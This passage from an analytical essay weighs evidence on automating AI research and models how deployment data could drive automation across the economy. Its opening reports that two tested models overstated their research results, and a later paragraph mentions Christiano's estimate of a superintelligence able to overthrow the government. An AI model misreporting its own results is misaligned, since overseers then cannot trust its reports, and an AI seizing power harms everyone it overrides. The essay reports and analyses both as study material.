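For example, if the human technique raised a test score from 40 to 60, a method that reached 43 would recover 15% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15%, the most of any model, and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%. Both spent thousands of dollars on experiments and overstated their results.

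This counts somewhat against Patel's view, since the models had the kind of checkable score that he thinks makes AI research easy to automate. It doesn't support Reed's view much either, because the models lacked a good idea rather than data from the economy. The result also covers only one technique. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so Epoch AI can't tell how much they would have found on their own. A fair test of each new generation therefore needs a new, unpublished discovery, and few are available.

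In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave well-equipped AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with agents' steady progress on tests where success is easy to verify. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, but the agents failed at the part of the work that no program was grading.

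Epoch AI saw something similar when it tested models on its own staff's work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, according to Hong. No check rejects a research article for being dull, but a wrong proof is easy to recognise, which is presumably why the 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes did not settle for their first attempts.

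These results are consistent with METR's findings if people at Anthropic still choose most of the ideas. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of them with AI. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

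### The laboratory as its own customer

Even a laboratory that sold nothing would still get deployment data, because its own staff use its models all day. This data is unusually good because the company owns the records, the users are experts who explain what went wrong, and an experiment that fails usually does so within hours or days. Patel notes that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

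This weakens Reed's later argument that AI research itself depends on skills people learn only from experience. People get that experience at AI companies, which can record it, train on it and try the new model on the next experiment. Lambert's gap between accurate models and useful ones also shrinks if thousands of employees complain whenever a new version is worse to work with.

For other occupations, the supply of tasks depends on whom the company employs. If a laboratory has 2,000 engineers and researchers and 20 lawyers, and each gives a model 20 tasks a day, the model would get 10 million technical tasks and 100,000 legal ones in a year of 250 working days. The legal tasks might be enough to learn from, but nearly all would concern one technology company's contracts, patents and lawsuits. A model trained on them could become very good at legal work for AI companies and still be unable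 to handle a custody case. Tasks in accounting, recruitment, marketing and office management would be similarly narrow, and there would be none from nursing, farming or bus driving.

The supply of data also changes as automation goes further. Much of the information now comes from people's corrections. If AI did all the research, nobody would rewrite its code or tell it that an experiment was pointless, and the laboratory would have only the results of its experiments. Those may be enough for improving training efficiency. But people's corrections are probably the best data for judging which research is worth doing, a task on which agents disappointed the original authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so a laboratory that wants to automate quickly would be wise to record many of them first.

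### What forecasters make of it

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo have seen much the same evidence but disagree about how far the loop would go. In the debate Patel hosted in late November 2026, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate, but this is still much higher than his 2025 estimate of about 10% for a similar event over a decade.

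Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Erdil and Kokotajlo may therefore disagree mostly about what happens after AI research is automated. If both gave an 80% chance that AI will take over AI research within three years, Kokotajlo would have to put the chance of an explosion following at 63% or more, and Erdil would have to put it between 13% and 25%.

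Kokotajlo expects automated research to fix data inefficiency quickly. Whether that is realistic depends on the size of the gap and on how quickly human researchers would close it on their own. If they doubled data efficiency every year, they would close a thousandfold gap in ten years, and automated research running ten times faster would close it in one. With the same speedup, automated research would close a millionfold gap in two years, or in ten if humans would have doubled efficiency only every five years. Nobody has a good measurement of the human pace, and Epoch AI's test suggests that the models of 2026 were still poor at finding the kind of idea needed.

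Some of the danger might come before AI systems have broad skills. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks that unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it. If he is right, such a system might be more powerful than people while still being very bad at jobs such as running a restaurant.

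Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, but he too expects major progress in the short term. He predicts that in 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop. If they can, the number of hours they need to learn a new game will be better evidence for or against Kokotajlo's forecast than the fact that they win.

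## How fast deployment could supply the missing data

If automated researchers do not soon find a way to learn most jobs from very little practice, they would need data from shops, hospitals and offices. It matters a great deal whether gathering that data takes two years or fifty. The time depends on how much work AI systems do, since each job produces data, and on how rare the informative events are and how long their results take to arrive.

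### An economy that produces its own training data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy with a great many tasks. Either workers or machines can do each task, and "machines" here includes AI systems, robots and computers. The output of one machine at task *i* is:

machine productivity = *f*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ^η

*A*ᵢ is the amount of useful data about the task, and *f*ᵢ is larger for tasks where data helps more. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so data has diminishing returns. The economists' simulations use η = 0.2, which means that doubling the data raises productivity by 15%.

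Data about a task comes from doing it:

*D*ᵢ today = *D*ᵢ at the start + all the work done on task *i* since then

It makes no difference who does the work. A dental surgery's booking records grow whether a receptionist or a model answers the telephone, so the receptionist helps to train a replacement. Records of one task can also help with another, and the useful data for a task is a weighted sum:

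*A*ᵢ = sum over all tasks *j* of *W*ᵢⱼ × *D*ⱼ

The weight *W*ᵢⱼ measures transfer, which is how much records of task *j* reveal about task *i*. For example, records of dental bookings might reveal a lot about hotel bookings. The model allows for any amount of transfer.

Firms give a task to machines when machines cost less than people per unit of output. People can therefore keep a task that machines could do if the machines bring in more money on other tasks.

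Whether machines eventually take over everything depends on how easily the output of one task can replace that of another, which is again an elasticity of substitution, σ. If no data carries over between tasks, machines take over all of them in the long run when:

σ ≤ 1/η

At η = 0.2 the limit is 5, which is very high. A hospital's tasks have a low σ because analysing more scans can't make up for a lack of nursing. As machines get better at reading scans, the hospital shifts effort to nursing, and the extra nursing produces the data that machines lack.

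Above the limit, if tasks also differ enough in how much they gain from data, firms instead concentrate machines on the tasks machines already do best. Most of the new data then comes from those tasks, and people permanently keep doing some of the others.

Transfer between tasks removes this exception. If machines can use data from each task to learn every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, they eventually take over all tasks, whatever the value of σ. This is a strong assumption. It fails if any chain is too long or too weak, or if a job's records have nothing in common with any other job's.

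### Why the last tasks take so long

"Eventually" could mean a very long time. Farboodi and colleagues first hold the number of machines fixed. If all tasks are alike, people and machines divide them as follows:

people's share / machines' share = (workers × worker productivity) / (machines × machine productivity)

Machines that become ten times as productive cut this ratio to a tenth. But with diminishing returns to data their productivity rises ever more slowly, and after a long time *t* people's share of tasks is proportional to:

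*t*^(−η/(1 − η))

This is a power law, and its steepness depends heavily on η.

| η | Productivity gain from doubling the data | Elapsed time before people's share halves | Elapsed time before it falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 16 times as long | 10,000 times as long |
| 0.28 | 21% | 6 times as long | 370 times as long |
| 0.5 | 41% | Twice as long | 10 times as long |

For example, if people still did 4% of tasks in year 10, their share would fall to 2% by year 160 at η = 0.2 and by year 20 at η = 0.5.

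Nobody knows the right exponent for a whole economy. Researchers working with Li Auto found an exponent of 0.188 for driving, and the Chinchilla formula for text uses 0.28, but both describe how fast a model's errors fall as data grows. To get from errors to productivity, Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the inverse of error, perhaps raised to some power, and they call this a substantial assumption. It seems wrong for surgery, where a robot that kills one patient in 50 is not half as useful as one that kills one in 100, because no hospital would use either.

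Progress could also start fast and end slowly. In one simulation, progress slows only after machines have taken over about 95% of tasks. This supports the rate claim for the last few percent of work, but gives little reason to expect a slow start.

Progress could be very uneven along the way. The economists also divide tasks into a closely connected core, such as software, and a periphery that benefits little from progress in the core. Machines take over the core first. If progress on one core task then starts to speed up the others even more, automation of the periphery may come later, because machines become too valuable in the core for anyone to use them elsewhere.

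Much of the slowness comes from the model's assumption that data arises only from ordinary production. In the model, nobody builds simulated offices or pays volunteers to wear cameras. Farboodi and colleagues regard the experts whom AI companies now hire as a temporary way of getting started. Because the model assumes Reed's view that the data must come from deployment, it can't be evidence for that view.

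This also assumes that learning methods stay the same. If automated researchers made machines a thousand times as sample-efficient, the effect would be like having a thousand times as much data. At η = 0.2, productivity would rise about fourfold (1,000^0.2). If people had been doing 20% of tasks, their share would drop to about 6% and then keep falling along the same kind of curve. A method that raised η would matter more in the long run because it would make the curve steeper.

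Another of this model's assumptions, that data never loses its value, makes automation look too fast. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) instead lets data depreciate. If 10% of the data went out of date each year, the stock would stop growing once it reached ten years' worth of new data. With a fixed number of machines, productivity would then level off and people would keep some tasks. This could happen if, as Bradley expects, offices keep changing as they adopt AI.

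### When the economy can build more machines

Farboodi and colleagues prove that once people can save money and invest it in more machines, output can become infinite within a finite time, even if extra data adds very little and machines wear out quickly. They assume that tasks are alike, that nothing transfers between them and that data lasts forever.

A simple version shows why. Suppose output *Y* equals the number of machines times their productivity, and people invest a fixed share *s* of it. Ignoring wear, output grows at the rate *s* × productivity. More output also means more data, so productivity rises with output, say as *Y*^ω, and:

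growth rate = *s* × *Y*^ω

At ω = 0.25, each doubling of output takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes 8.4 and the third 7.1, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 63 years in total.

Infinite output is impossible, so the model's result is better read as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, stops it. Wages nevertheless stop rising in the long run. The explosion requires both data and machines, so it resembles the one Erdil described, in which the whole economy grows along with AI. It would be very different from a software-only explosion because it requires building factories.

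### Rare events and long tails

The model treats every record of a task as equally useful. In practice, an AI system learns almost nothing from the ten-thousandth ordinary invoice but may learn a lot from a rare kind of fraud. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate how much a large number of copies would help.

Take an event that occurs once in a million jobs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* jobs is:

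1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*

If an event occurs in one job in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% over a million jobs and 95% over three million. Few accountants would ever see such an event. But if 10,000 copies of a model each did 20 jobs a day, they would complete three million jobs in 15 days. Rarity alone is therefore not much of an obstacle for a widely used model. However, if the model had poor sample efficiency and needed 100 examples to learn what to do, it would need about 100 million jobs, which would take 500 days.

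The other illustration is about how varied rare events are. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common situation in a job is proportional to 1/*k*², then after *n* jobs, the chance that the next job brings a situation nobody has recorded is roughly 0.69/√*n*.

| Jobs recorded | Chance that the next job brings something new |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7%, or 1 in 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.7%, or 1 in 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,450 |

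Doing a hundred times as many jobs cuts the unseen share to a tenth. Patel expects this kind of pattern in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He guesses that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. Learning might follow a power law in the number of copies at work.

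How quickly returns diminish depends on the field. If frequencies fell only as 1/*k*^1.2, the unseen share would fall as *n*^(−1/6), and a hundred times as many jobs would only about halve it. Deployment would stay useful for much longer in a field with such a long tail than it might in consulting. A new situation does not always lead to failure, though, because a good worker can often reason from similar cases.

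### What search engines gain from their users

Search engines have long used records of people's searches, so they provide some evidence. In an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine, researchers kept the algorithm fixed and varied only how much data about past searches it could use. They took 1,000 queries from each of five groups and ran every query with 12 different amounts of data.

Cliqz could match the quality of Google's results for certain types of query. Its overall disadvantage came from rare queries, and more data about these improved its results. This fits the long-tail illustration quite well, because each rare query hardly matters on its own, but together they made up 74% of the traffic.

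Better data doesn't necessarily attract customers, though. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate what would happen if Google shared its query and click data with Microsoft, and concluded that the effect on market shares might be limited. Users' habits seem to matter more. In the 2026 version of the study, they estimate that removing obstacles such as inattention and the effort of switching would double the market share of Microsoft's Bing.

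Search is an easy case for learning from users, since a click arrives within seconds.

### Waiting for results

More copies can't make a result arrive sooner. If a model needs five rounds of feedback and each takes two years, it needs ten years, however many copies are running. Reed makes the same point when he writes that contact with the real world happens "in serial time", meaning one step after another. The total is:

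total time = rounds × (time to do the jobs + wait for results + time to retrain)

Running more copies of a model shortens only the time it takes to do the jobs. Faster engineering can shorten the retraining, and Cursor already updates its coding model every five hours. Neither shortens the wait for results, which depends on the kind of work. Five rounds of deployment and retraining would take about a month for advertisements whose sales figures arrive within a week, but half a century for hip implants that have to last ten years.

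But extra copies can sometimes reduce the number of rounds. Suppose one of 32 ways of running a clinic is best, and each two-year trial shows which half of the remaining ways contains it. Finding it would take ten years with five trials in a row, but only two years if 32 similar clinics each tried a different way at the same time. This works only if someone can list the possibilities beforehand. If people need each result to decide what to try next, or if competitors respond to each result, the rounds have to happen one after another.

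An early sign can also be used in place of the final result. A surgeon might judge a hip implant from an X-ray after one year instead of waiting ten. This shortens each round by nine years but brings back the problem of Goodhart's law, because training would favour implants that look good after a year.

### Learning as a group

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a large group of AIs could learn jobs quickly even if each learned slowly. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggests thinking of the AIs as a company within a company.

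The group would work out which skills it lacked, build its own training tasks and update every copy. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, it could learn a job sooner with enough copies:

time for the group = time for a person × 1,000 / number of copies

If a person needs two years to learn a job and an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience, the AI needs 2,000 years of it. 20,000 copies working at once and pooling their experience would collect that much in about five weeks.

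This is a good answer to the objection that AI learns inefficiently, but it assumes that 20,000 employers would take on beginners at the same time. Unlike a new employee, whose mistakes harm one firm, copies of a model would make the same mistakes in every firm until the next update. Many employers would refuse, and others would not let an AI company train on their records. The copies could reduce this problem by practising in simulations first and entering real workplaces once they were reasonably competent.

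The five-week figure also excludes the time spent waiting for results. If the job were preparing tax returns and the tax authority took a year to reply, the group would have 2,000 years of experience after five weeks but would have received no replies.

Kokotajlo's exception for winning a war also applies to managing a pandemic or running a central bank, where trials are few and each differs from the last. People have the same problem, though. A general may have fought in only one or two wars, so an AI system would not need a thousand wars' experience to compete with one. It would need to learn as much from military history and exercises as the general did, and Kokotajlo's method doesn't help with that.

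### If deployment sets the pace

Deployment would probably reach large, uniform kinds of work first. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point out that training or adapting a model for a task is a fixed cost, so AI's advantage depends on the scale of the task. The number of jobs needed to recover the cost is:

jobs needed = training cost / (cost per job for a person − cost per job for AI)

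Patel describes a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told the biologist that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worth repeating the training for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for every other small task. If training costs $1 million, and a job costs $50 when a person does it and $10 when AI does, the training pays off after 25,000 jobs. If AI agents could build the training tasks themselves and the cost of training fell to $10,000, it would pay off after 250 jobs.

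Progress that depended on deployment would also be easier to see. Reed expects finding customers and collecting data to be slow, and would welcome that. He thinks AI policy may be paying too much attention to what companies do with models internally. This goes too far even if he is right about most work. A laboratory can still develop dangerous skills in fields where it can check the results itself, such as breaking into computer systems, so governments would need to watch both deployment and internal work.

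Early evidence of whether AI progress depends on data from real-world deployment would also be useful. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra proposes looking at how well training on easily collected data, from games, simulations and a company's internal use of AI, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights. If it carries over well, the speed of AI progress is less likely to depend on deployment.

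Reed argues that organisations with records of real economic activity have much more power than they realise. He says Ukraine is already using its position, and Europe could benefit from its long history of science and industry. How much power they have depends on how easily an AI company can get similar data elsewhere. In the long-tail illustration, the first 10,000 jobs reduce the unseen share from 100% to 0.7%. For a company that already has a million jobs, buying another million reduces it only from 0.07% to 0.05%. A hospital with ordinary records should therefore expect a better price if it sells early or together with other hospitals. Ukraine can wait, because few others have comparable data on drone warfare.

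Holding out for a better price for data would make automation slower than in the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, where all firms share their data for free. Even with free sharing, the economy collects the wrong mix of data, because no firm takes into account how its data helps others. When σ is below 1/η, a planner would first move more machines into tasks with little data, accepting lower output for a while to get past the bottleneck sooner. A government that wanted faster automation could do something similar by paying for records in neglected fields.

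AI companies could also avoid bargaining by entering industries themselves. Reed thinks their best strategy may be to choose a few industries and run businesses in them end to end. He cites David Oks's argument that AI is more likely to displace workers through new, fully automated firms than through existing firms that adopt it. An AI company that owned a chain of clinics could learn from what happened to its patients without another firm's permission. But it would see only its own patients, and rival clinics would have a good reason to stop sending it their data.

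Owning the clinics might not secure a lasting lead either. Patel expects competition to stay fierce, because earlier advantages that were supposed to be self-reinforcing, such as having more chatbot users, have done little to keep rivals away. Patel also expects rivals to copy the first working form of continual learning soon after its release, because using the product would reveal how it worked.
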